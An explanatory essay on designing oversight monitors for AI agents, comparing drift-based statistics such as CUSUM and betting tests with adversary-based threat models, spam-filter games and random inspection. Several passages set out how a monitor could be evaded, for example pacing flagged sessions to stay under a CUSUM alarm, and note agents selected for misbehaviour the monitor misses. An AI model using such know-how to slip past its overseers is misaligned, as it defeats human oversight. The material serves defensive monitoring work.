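# Should AI oversight assume worst-case adversaries or random drift by default?

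## What separates an adversary from random drift?

AI oversight is the work of watching what AI systems and their users do, so that someone can step in when a system leaks data, helps with a crime or goes against its instructions. Much of this work is done by monitors, which are people, rules or models that review activity and flag some of it for a closer look. A monitor's designer has to guess how future cases will differ from those already seen. They might differ because of drift, where the world changes for reasons unrelated to the monitor, or because of an adversary, who studies the monitor and looks for a way past it. The designer's guess determines the threshold for flagging, how to test the monitor and how far to trust the test results.

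### Monitors and their two errors

Suppose a company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing code or booking travel, run 1,000,000 sessions a day, and something really harmful happens in 100 of them. The base rate, the share of sessions that are really harmful, is then 0.01%. Nobody can read a million transcripts, so a model gives each session a suspicion score, and the monitor flags every session that scores above a threshold.

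A monitor that uses a threshold to flag sessions will make two kinds of mistake. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful sessions it misses. Because some harmless sessions look worse than some harmful ones, moving the threshold lowers one rate only by raising the other. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) measures this tradeoff for a monitor that tries to catch agents leaking information. At a strict threshold, the monitor flagged 0.1% of calls in the episodes where the agent refused to leak, but it caught only 21% of the leaking calls. A looser threshold, with a nominal false positive rate of 5% per call, caught far more of the leaking episodes, but about three in four flags were false.

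The proportion of flags that are false depends on the base rate of harmful sessions. Suppose the company's monitor catches 80% of harmful sessions at a false positive rate of 1%. On a test set that is half harmful, about 99 flags in 100 would be correct. On the company's real traffic, the same monitor at the same threshold would flag 80 harmful sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns against reading too much into benchmark scores because benchmarks contain far more misuse than any deployed system encounters. It also argues that, in practice, review capacity determines the threshold. A team that can read 1,000 sessions a day has to hold the false positive rate near 0.1% and accept that the monitor will miss some harmful sessions at that threshold.

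Which error is worse depends on the job. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, assumed for one calculation that losing a legitimate email is ten times as bad as letting a piece of spam through. For the company, a miss may well be worse than a false flag, because checking a false flag takes a reviewer a few minutes, while a customer could lose its database if a session is missed.

### Drift

The easiest assumption is that nothing changes. I.i.d. data are cases that come independently from one fixed distribution, so that last month's sessions are a fair guide to next month's. Thresholds can go wrong quickly once the new cases differ from the old. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, a threshold that should have flagged about one refusing episode in twenty flagged 29% of them when the researchers moved from training episodes to new ones. (Some of that gap may be overfitting to the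 training episodes, with no change in the agents at all.)

*Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines drift as any change over time in the joint probability of X and y (P_t(X, y) ≠ P_{t+1}(X, y)), where X is what the monitor can observe and y is the correct label. This definition includes changes from any cause. Stochastic drift is the narrower case in which the change does not depend on the monitor.

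Drift can occur in the inputs. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. P(X) changes because the pictures look different, but P(y | X) does not, because what counts as a cat is the same. The company would see this kind of drift if its customers started using agents for tax returns. Lu and colleagues note that some writers call it "virtual" drift, because the true boundary between the classes has not moved. It can still cause problems, since a monitor can do badly on kinds of session it has hardly seen.

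The base rate can also change. During a pandemic, the same cough is more likely to mean the disease, although sick people cough just as they did before. Here P(y) changes while P(X | y) stays the same. Base rates can vary widely. Fawcett cites a man who measured his own mail for a month and found that the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%.

What counts as harmful can also change. This is concept shift, a change in P(y | X), which means the same input should get a different label. The textbook's everyday example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a medical example, in which a hazy pattern on a chest X-ray that doctors might once have labelled bacterial pneumonia could, after 2020, be COVID-19. If a new law forbids something the company's agents used to do every day,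 its monitor is immediately out of date.

Methods for handling drift work only if the change has some structure, such as being slow or affecting only the base rate. The textbook illustrates this with an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same but every "cat" label becomes "dog" and vice versa. The unlabelled pictures are the same as if nothing had changed, so no method could detect the swap without new labels.

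### Adversaries

An adversarial sequence is a series of cases about which the designer assumes nothing, so it may be the worst possible one. The idea comes from online learning theory, where a learner handles cases one at a time and finds out after each one how well it did. Theorists describe the sequence as chosen by an adversary, which can be oblivious or adaptive. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) defines an oblivious adversary as one that chooses the whole sequence in advance. An adaptive adversary chooses each new case after seeing how the learner, or in oversight the monitor, responded to earlier ones.

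An attacker who writes a thousand malicious requests on Sunday and sends them all on Monday is oblivious, while one who rewords a blocked request and tries again is adaptive. An adaptive adversary can do much more damage. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) construct one that looks only at the learner's first action and, if it was wrong, imposes the maximum loss in every later round. An oblivious adversary can't do this, because its sequence of losses doesn't depend on what the learner does.

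The word "adversary" is a little misleading here, since an oblivious adversary need not be a person or bear ill will. A guarantee against every fixed sequence also covers weather, fashion and bad luck, though it is a very cautious way to treat them.

### Does the change depend on the monitor?

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) made the distinction that still separates the two assumptions. According to the paper, learners built for drift let the data change over time but "do not allow this change to be a function of the classifier itself". So the test for an adversary is whether the sessions would have changed differently if the company had run a different monitor, or none.

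Fawcett's spam contains both drift and adversarial change. The word "christmas" surges late in the year, and a wave of advertisements for "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards came and went in 2003. Those changes would have happened without spam filters, but spellings like "v.ia.g.ra" exist only to get past a filter that looks for the ordinary spelling.

Statistics alone don't show whether an adversary caused a shift. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) points out that an adversary can produce any of the kinds of shift described above. The word "drift" doesn't help much either, since *An overview of concept drift applications* (Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama) lists adversary actions as one source of drift, alongside changing tastes and populations. The claim that a monitor "handles drift" is therefore ambiguous unless the source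 of the drift is specified.

A change can also depend on the monitor without an adversary causing it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) uses hospitals to distinguish external causes of change from internal ones. An ageing population changes the mix of patients regardless of what software the hospital runs. But when a model predicts which patients will soon return, staff follow up with the high-risk ones, and this helps some of them recover at home, which makes the predictions about them wrong. A patient who exaggerates symptoms to get the follow-up care is gaming the model, but not necessarily out of malice.

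The test is about cause and effect, so the direct way to run it is an experiment. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes one, designed because ordinary drift detectors raise the same alarm whether or not the model caused the change. For some cases, the method replaces the classifier by dividing the range of an input into bands, giving every case in a band the same label, and swapping the labels after a fixed number of cases. If cases then become more or less common in a band depending on its label, the data are responding to the decisions. When the simulated data did not respond, the method raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs. It also became weaker as the researchers returned more cases to an ordinary classifier. The results come from simulated streams and from datasets to which the researchers had added the effect themselves,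 so they show that the experiment can work in principle. To use this method, a live monitor would have to make some arbitrary decisions on purpose.

### The ground in between

Dependence comes in degrees. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey a field that tries to measure it. Write θ for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once somebody deploys it. The data are ε-sensitive if, for any two settings θ and θ′,

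W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖.

W measures how far apart two distributions are, so ε caps how much the data can shift for a given change in the model. At ε = 0, the data do not respond to the model. When ε is small enough and the loss function is well behaved, repeated retraining is guaranteed to settle on a model that no longer needs replacing. Above that limit, retraining may not settle.

ε is an incomplete measure of hostility because it measures the size of the response to a prediction but not its direction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who all follow a navigation app onto the same side road and jam it. They respond strongly to the prediction without trying to undermine it. The basic version also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data twice, which doesn't hold for anyone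 who learns from the first attempt.

Selection that nobody intends is close to the drift end. Suppose the company retrains its monitor on sessions that reviewers have confirmed as harmful. The reviewers only saw sessions that the old monitor had flagged, so whatever it missed never enters the training data. Fybish and Susnjak describe the same loop in lending, where a bank learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved. Or suppose the company keeps the versions of its agents that attract few flags and retires the rest. The survivors include agents that behave well and agents that misbehave in ways the monitor can't detect. Over many rounds the process favours both equally, so the result can look like evasion even if no agent planned it.

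Further along are real opponents with real limits. A threat model is a statement of what an opponent wants, knows and can do, and each part of it can be modest. Some opponents can't see the monitor: if flagged sessions go quietly to a reviewer and the user gets no message, the user has little to learn from. Arora and colleagues make memory itself a dial, from an oblivious adversary with a memory of zero rounds to an adaptive one whose memory has no bound. Other opponents face costs. Dalvi and colleagues, who treat filtering as a game between classifier and adversary, observe that a spammer won't disguise an advertisement so thoroughly that it stops selling the product. (Theorists also study "smoothed" adversaries, whose choices pick up some random noise on the way.)

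The most extreme adversary knows everything about the monitor, adapts to every response and has unlimited money. Dalvi and colleagues assume that both sides have complete knowledge to simplify the mathematics, but concede that this is unlikely in practice.

### What the company would build

If the company assumes drift, it takes a random sample of recent sessions, has people label them, and sets the threshold to match its review capacity. It repeats this every month or whenever the traffic starts to look different. It judges the monitor by its average performance on recent data. If the monitor caught 80 of the 100 harmful sessions each day last month, the company expects it to catch roughly 80 a day next month.

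Suppose the people behind those 80 sessions find a wording that gets past the monitor, and share it. The monitor then catches none of their sessions, and total flags fall from 10,079 to 9,999 a day. Nobody would notice that drop, because chance alone moves the count of false flags by about 100 from one day to the next. Reviewers would notice that they no longer find anything harmful, but they would see the same thing if the misuse had stopped.

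A company that assumes an adversary pays people to try to get harmful sessions past the monitor, and judges the monitor by the worst result they achieve. It hides the monitor's scores and avoids telling users what triggered a flag. It prefers evidence that is hard to fake, such as which files the agent deleted, over the wording of a request. These measures make sense if someone is trying to evade the monitor. But if most of the 100 harmful sessions are accidents, such as an agent emptying the wrong folder, much of this effort is wasted, and reviewing a larger random sample of ordinary sessions might have done more good.

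Before choosing, the company could test whether it faces an adversary or random drift by varying the monitor's decisions at random, as Gower-Winter and colleagues do, and checking whether the harmful sessions change in response. But it would need to find those sessions without relying on the monitor. If 0.01% of sessions are harmful, a random audit of 1,000 sessions a day would find one about every ten days.

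## How does a monitor built for drift work?

If the company concludes that nobody is working against its monitor, it can follow a routine that statisticians and factory engineers have long used. The company records how the monitor normally behaves, picks a number to track, watches it for a change, finds the cause, and retrains.

### Setting a baseline

The first step is to fix a reference period, such as the last four weeks of sessions. A long period averages out the effects of weekends and holidays, while a short one better resembles next week's traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used old ChatGPT conversations to predict how OpenAI's next models would behave. They chose a long period, but later analysis suggested that the most recent data might have worked better. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more during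 one model's deployment than between that model and its successor.

A baseline from one system may not suit another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports on drift alarms developed on dialogues with GPT-4o-mini and then applied unchanged to two other models. One alarm, a version of the cumulative-sum test explained below, caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also went off in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues where nothing had changed.

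Next the company needs a number to track. The monitor already provides one, the share of sessions it flags. The share that are harmful would be more useful, but measuring it takes human labels, which are expensive and can arrive late (in payment fraud, often weeks after the transaction). *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a compromise in which each week's traffic gets many cheap labels from a model and a few from humans, which are used to correct for the model's errors.

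Pooling all the data into one number can hide a change that affects only part of it. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild drop in quality on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the drop, even when an expensive AI judge scored 30% of the items, while one that tracked each topic separately detected it on the same budget. The company has the same problem if it tracks only its total of about 10,000 flags a day, so it should keep a separate count for each customer or type of task.

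### The cumulative-sum test

Suppose a customer runs 100 sessions a day and the monitor normally flags 1% of them. The company is worried about a rise to 3%, which might mean that an update has broken the customer's agent. It could set an alert for any day with three or more flags, but that alert would go off on about 8% of ordinary days. A higher threshold would miss most of the days when the rate had risen to 3%. A daily alert also ignores the counts from earlier days.

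The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence over time. Write f₀(x) for the probability of an outcome x at the normal rate and f₁(x) for its probability at the feared rate. The test starts with W₀ = 0 and after session n computes

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln[f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)]).

The monitor raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold b. In the example, a flagged session adds ln(0.03/0.01) = ln 3 = 1.10, because flags are three times as likely at the feared rate of 3% as at the normal rate of 1%. A clean session adds ln(0.97/0.99), which is −0.0204. At the normal rate, the sum falls by about 0.009 per session on average, and the floor at zero keeps a long run of clean sessions from offsetting later flags. At 3%, the sum rises by about 0.0132 per session on average. With b = ln 1000 = 6.9, the alarm comes after about 525 sessions, or just over five days. Those sessions would contain about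 16 flags, compared with about five at the normal rate.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a stream of random numbers whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th observation, too little to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have been faster but would have set off a false alarm at observation 112.

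*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, presents the proof that a threshold of ln γ gives an average of at least γ observations between false alarms. For the customer, that means at least 1,000 sessions. The bound is very loose here, since the true average is well over 100,000. If the company ran the same test on every customer, it could expect fewer than ten false alarms across its million daily sessions.

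E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954. Lorden later considered every procedure that averages at least γ observations between false alarms, and judged each by its expected delay in detecting a change that happens at the worst moment, after the most misleading data possible. In 1971 Lorden proved that CUSUM is optimal on this measure in the limit as γ grows, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal for every γ. So the standard tool for drift guards against a worst case, but only in the timing of the change. The theorems assume that the observations are independent and that the designer knows the rates before and after the change.

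### Staying below the break-even rate

If the monitor flags a share p of the customer's sessions, the sum gains 1.10p and loses 0.0204(1 − p) per session on average. These balance at p = 1.82%. At a steady rate of 1.8%, nearly double the normal rate, the sum still tends downward, and only a chance cluster of flags can push it over the threshold. If the flags fall at random, this happens about once every 2,500 sessions. The company would therefore get some warning of ordinary drift to 1.8%, though it might well dismiss an isolated alarm as false.

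An opponent who knows the test, and can tell which sessions the monitor will flag, could prevent clusters by following every flagged session with 54 clean ones. The clean sessions bring the sum back to zero before the next flag, so it never rises above 1.10, however long this goes on. The flag rate is then 1 in 55, or 1.82%. Nothing would keep ordinary drift at that rate or space its flags so evenly.

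The company could set the feared rate at 1.5% instead, lowering the break-even rate to about 1.23%. But the test would then take about 950 sessions to catch a customer at 3%, up from 525. Lorden also analysed a version that uses whichever new rate best fits the data, so the rate doesn't have to be specified in advance. Its expected delay is still roughly b divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the new distribution is from the old, so small changes still take a long time to detect. For a rise from 1% to 1.1%, even a test designed for that change needs about 140,000 sessions at the same threshold.

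### Watching without an end date

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur on average, but anyone who runs it long enough will get one. That is acceptable if an alarm takes a reviewer ten minutes to check, but less so if it means taking a product offline.

Repeating an ordinary significance test is much worse, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. Li ran a test at the 5% level on a rolling window after each new observation, which the paper describes as standard industry practice. It raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) finds a similar flaw in popular drift detectors. One of them, ADWIN, limits the chance of a false alarm within a single window, but the number of windows grows as the data come in.

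Anytime-valid tests fix this by keeping the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below a chosen level α, no matter how long the company watches or how often it looks. The usual explanation involves a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Each bet must be fair, meaning that the gambler can't expect to profit if the claim is true. In that case, the gambler's chance of ever reaching a wealth of 1/α is at most α, a result called Ville's inequality. So the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%.

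In the customer's case, one fair bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 3 after a flagged session and by 0.97/0.99 after a clean one. At the normal rate, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1. The logarithms of these multipliers are CUSUM's 1.10 and −0.0204, so on a log scale both tests score each session the same way. Unlike CUSUM's score, the gambler's wealth has no floor. After 10,000 normal sessions the gambler is almost broke, and if the flag rate then rose to 3%, it would take about 7,000 sessions just to win back the losses. Practical versions reduce this problem by adjusting the bets as the data come in.

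Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, tested several betting monitors on 925 cases in 23 simulated environments. A robust model gives a range for each probability instead of a single number, and the monitor should raise an alarm only if a true probability lies outside its range. In the 148 cases where the model was right, every monitor's false alarm rate stayed below the 5% limit (α). An idealised monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm in 210,221 runs. The researchers' new monitor missed 5.0% of these, and two earlier designs missed 15.8% and 21.5%.

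The false alarm guarantee in these experiments holds even if an adversary picks new probabilities at every step, as long as they stay within the model's ranges. There is no comparable guarantee against misses, because what a monitor can detect depends on which features of the data it bets on. In one environment, an agent moves left or right along a line, and the model predicts that each move will go the wrong way 25% of the time. But a wind blows to the right, so moves to the left fail more often than predicted and moves to the right fail less often. One of the earlier designs uses only the probability the model assigned to each outcome. When the agent moves left and right equally often, the errors cancel, outcomes with a predicted probability of 25% happen 25% of the time, and the monitor can't detect the wind. A monitor that also uses the agent's position detects it easily. The first monitor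 misses the wind by accident, but someone who knew which features a monitor uses could deliberately cause changes it can't detect.

### After the alarm

An alarm shows that the number has moved, but the company still has to find out why. The customer's agent may be misbehaving, or the customer may have started a new kind of harmless work. The monitor itself may also have changed. Many monitors run on another company's model, which the supplier can update without telling anyone.

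Li's method checks for that last possibility. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of examples, called anchors, and the AI judge rescores a few of them at regular intervals. Since the anchors and their labels never change, any consistent shift in the scores must come from the judge. In tests with a real update from one Gemini model to another, the method correctly attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs. When the judge got stricter instructions, the method gave the correct verdict 110 times out of 120. Anchors can't show whether a change in the sessions themselves is drift or evasion. Telling those apart would take an experiment like the one Gower-Winter and colleagues designed.

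If the world really has changed, the company labels recent sessions, retrains the monitor and sets a new threshold. Reusing old scores is a mistake. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) measured the effect with a system that answers multiple-choice questions and is allowed to miss the right answer 10% of the time. After the researchers swapped in a smaller model, the system missed 9.9% of the time when calibrated on fresh data and 16.4% when calibrated on the previous model's scores.

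How often to retrain depends on how fast the change is, and some developers do it weekly for detectors of jailbreaks (inputs written to make a model give help it is meant to refuse). But frequent retraining can hide gradual change, because each new reference period redefines what is normal. A customer whose flag rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, and then to 1.4%, may never look unusual compared with the month before. The company can guard against this by also keeping the original baseline, although *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn, drift or face adaptive inputs.

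### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

These methods work on events that happen often enough to count. Some failures are too rare to appear in any sample of practical size, yet they will happen over billions of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate the risk of such failures from a sample that contains none.

Their method relies on the randomness in a model's answers. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may comply on the thousandth. The elicitation probability p of a query is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and it can be informative even when it is tiny. The method turns each p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for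 the highest scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a and b are constants (this b has nothing to do with CUSUM's threshold). On a graph this is a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. The score that only one query in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a, and converting this back into a probability gives a forecast for the most dangerous of n queries.

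The forecasts were tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but even a rough warning of a failure that nobody has yet seen is useful.

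The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model, while their simulated attackers were non-adaptive and didn't learn from refusals. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that even rewording a query with no intent to attack could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Their main contribution is a way to measure that probability with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference.

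Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can fail without any adversary. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply when it should refuse. A test of a million prompts probably contains no such prompt, while ten billion real ones contain about a hundred. If those prompts are of a different kind from the rest, the line through the ten highest scores describes the wrong prompts. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its rare failures follow the line. This cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. The improvement was smaller on the toxic prompts, where the median factor was 3.3 for one small model.

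For more common failures, the company could replay old conversations. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst was 21 times too low, for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. For the model with the strictest test, the replays did no better overall than assuming that each rate would not change. OpenAI has started to use the method in its safety reviews, according to its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*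 (2026).

The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfect simulation, changes in what users asked would have put the worst forecast off by a factor of only about 2.5. This is good evidence that ordinary traffic changes slowly enough for past conversations to be useful for forecasting. But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that replays lose resolution for very rare events, and each replay covers only one reply, so it leaves out users who try again after a refusal. Old conversations also can't contain jailbreaks invented after the release.

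## How does a monitor built for an adversary work?

A designer who expects an adversary has to start from what the adversary could do, since past sessions aren't a reliable guide. The designer writes down a threat model, assumes the adversary knows how the monitor works, and chooses the monitor with the best worst-case result.

### Describing the opponent

A threat model can be a few sentences long. The company might write that its opponent wants to copy a customer's database, can give the agent any instructions and open ten accounts a week, but can't alter the log of files the agent opened. That last assumption lets the monitor rely on the log. If it is false, perhaps because the opponent works in the company's IT department, any guarantee based on it is void. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore advises AI developers to state their assumptions,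 and the kinds of attacker they have in mind, next to each claim about what a safeguard prevents.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes attackers on machine learning systems who differ in access and knowledge. Some can only send inputs and see the answers, while others can tamper with the training data or source code. Their knowledge of the system ranges from what any user sees to everything about it.

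The usual advice is to assume that the attacker knows as much as possible about the monitor. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies the same principle to machine learning, because nobody can count on keeping a defence's design secret. Employees leave, documents leak, and users can learn a lot from what gets blocked. A monitor that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one, but the reverse isn't true. The designer can still keep a small secret, such as which sessions reviewers will read tomorrow, provided the monitor works even when the attacker knows how the company picks them.

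### Choosing by the worst result

Write T for the set of attacks that the threat model allows, and L(m, a) for the harm done when monitor m faces attack a. The worst-case rule, or minimax, is to choose the m that minimises

max L(m, a), over all attacks a in T.

Suppose one monitor reads the wording of requests and catches 90% of the harmful sessions in last month's records, while another checks the file log and catches 70%. The first catches only 5% if opponents reword their requests, but the second still catches 60% if they do their best to keep the log looking normal. A designer who expects drift picks the first monitor, and one who follows the worst-case rule picks the second. If nobody is trying to evade the monitor, the second misses 20 more of the 100 harmful sessions each day than the first would.

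The result depends heavily on T. If T includes altering the log, both monitors might catch nothing in the worst case, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. If T leaves out something that real opponents can do, the guarantee doesn't cover them. (Online learning theory applies a similar rule to regret, a learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight.)

### A game between a filter and a spammer

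The worst-case rule leaves out the opponent's motives. Dalvi and colleagues included them in their game by giving each side its own payoffs. In their experiments, the filter earned 1 point for each email it classified correctly and lost 1 for each spam it let through. For each legitimate email it blocked, it lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the run. The spammer earned 20 points for each spam that got through and, in the simplest version, lost 1 point for each word added to disguise it, so adding more than 20 words to an email always left the spammer with a net loss.

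The researchers first trained an ordinary filter on untampered mail. A spammer who knew this filter completely then disguised each message with as little effort as possible. Finally, the researchers worked out the filter's best response to the spammer's strategy.

The ordinary filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and adds the evidence up. If p is the probability that an email is spam, blocking it earns p − 10(1 − p) points on average, and delivering it earns (1 − p) − p. Blocking is better when the odds of spam, p/(1 − p), are above 5.5. If the penalty for blocking a legitimate email is 1,000 points instead of 10, the odds have to be above 500.5.

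Each innocent-looking word that the spammer adds lowers the message's score a little on a log scale. Suppose each word lowers it by 0.5. A message 3 units above the threshold then needs six added words, and the spammer gives up 6 points to gain 20. A message 12 units above the threshold would need 24 words, and giving up 24 points to gain 20 isn't worthwhile, so the spammer sends it unchanged and the filter catches it.

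For the best reply, write A(x) for what the spammer sends in place of an original message x. Legitimate senders don't disguise anything, so the only thing to recalculate is how likely each message x′ is to come from the spammer:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′.

The filter treats a harmless-looking message as suspicious if many spam messages would look like it once disguised. It assigns zero probability to receiving spam in a form that the spammer would have disguised before sending.

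Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. These are the results with a penalty of 10 points for blocking legitimate mail:

| Spammer's method | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Legitimate mail blocked by ordinary filter | Spam missed by adversary-aware filter | Legitimate mail blocked by adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
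| No disguise | 94 | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Adding words, at a price per word | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Adding words, at a price per letter | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter. The adversary-aware filter did about as well against disguised spam as the ordinary filter did against undisguised spam, except when the spammer used synonyms.

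### Why false positives fell

The filter that guarded against more attacks blocked less legitimate mail than the ordinary filter. The ordinary filter blocked two legitimate emails because they looked like spam. The other filter treated their suspicious look as evidence that they were legitimate, because a spammer who knew the filter would never have sent them in that form.

Two emails out of 2,412 are weak evidence, but a later study found larger effects. In *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) simulated a spammer who could add up to two words to each message. On three collections of email, their adversary-aware filter had a lower false positive rate than an ordinary one: 3.7% instead of 6.6%, 13.2% instead of 28.3%, and 3.9% instead of 4.0%. It also missed less of the disguised spam, with a false negative rate of 18.7%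 instead of 60.1% on the first collection.

The benefit depends on the spammer being as well informed as the designer assumes. Dalvi and colleagues don't report how their adversary-aware filter handled undisguised spam, but their formula implies a serious weakness. It assigns zero probability of being spam to any message that a clever spammer would have disguised, so the filter would deliver that message if a careless spammer sent it undisguised. A filter designed to be the best reply to one opponent can therefore fail against a less capable one. The worst-case rule would avoid this if the threat model also included careless spammers.

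Ordinary drift caused less trouble. When Dalvi and colleagues trained both filters on the mailing list and ran them on a different collection of email, they did only slightly worse than filters trained on that collection. But when the game ran for more rounds, it never settled. Words that the spammer added became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. They then stopped being signs of spam, and the spammer used them again. The filter's average payoff alternated between two values.

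### Opponents who have to learn

Dalvi's game also assumes that the filter's designer knows the spammer's payoffs. Naveiro and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their method simulates many possible spammers with different payoffs and beliefs, works out what each would do with a given message, and uses the share who would choose each disguise as its probability. When the real spammer behaved almost as expected, this did about as well as the pure game solution. As the spammer's behaviour moved further from expectations, the pure game solution became less accurate, while the new method stayed above 87% accuracy. But both error rates rose as the designer grew more uncertain and allowed for a wider range of spammers, so information about real opponents is useful even to a designer who is preparing for clever ones.

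Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to the assumption about the spammer's knowledge, which they called unrealistic. Real attackers have to learn about a filter from prior knowledge, observation and experiment. Lowd and Meek simulated a spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. Depending on the filter and the words available, the spammer needed a median of about 9,000 to 261,000 test messages. More than half the time, the resulting disguise cost at most 17% more than the cheapest one possible. In 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against another, the spammer never found a starting point. (These runs don't count towards the other figures.)

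These results only partly support the objection. The spammer started out ignorant but usually learned enough, so secrecy mostly delays an attacker. The delay is still useful because thousands of similar test messages from one account are easy to notice, and the company can change the monitor in the meantime. Lowd and Meek left open how well an attacker would do against a filter that changes often. The delay may be shorter now, since NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to get past a machine-learning classifier.

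Many real attackers don't go to that much trouble. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake login pages used to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it, using simple image edits such as cropping and blurring. A design that assumes complete knowledge overestimates these attackers, although their edits still left the detector unsure.

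### Random inspection

If reviewers read sessions picked at random, the company can publish its inspection rate without revealing which sessions they will read. An opponent can't plan around the selection because nobody has made it yet.

Suppose a violator gains g if nobody notices and loses d if caught. At an inspection rate q, the violator's average gain is (1 − q)g − qd. This is negative, and the violation is no longer worth attempting, when

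q > g/(g + d).

With g = 1 and d = 9, the company has to inspect more than 10% of sessions. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, write the same threshold as g/p, where p is the full penalty before subtracting the gain, so p = 10 here. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, give the real example of China, which fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. If all of that turnover were profit, the authorities would need to inspect more than 20% of exports at the lower fine and more than 10% at the higher one.

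The calculation so far assumes that an inspector always recognises a violation. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) adds a probability λ that an inspection catches one, which raises the required inspection rate to g/(λ(g + d)). If the company's reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful sessions they read, they have to read more than 12.5% of all sessions to deter the violator. If they recognise fewer than 10%, even reading every session won't be enough.

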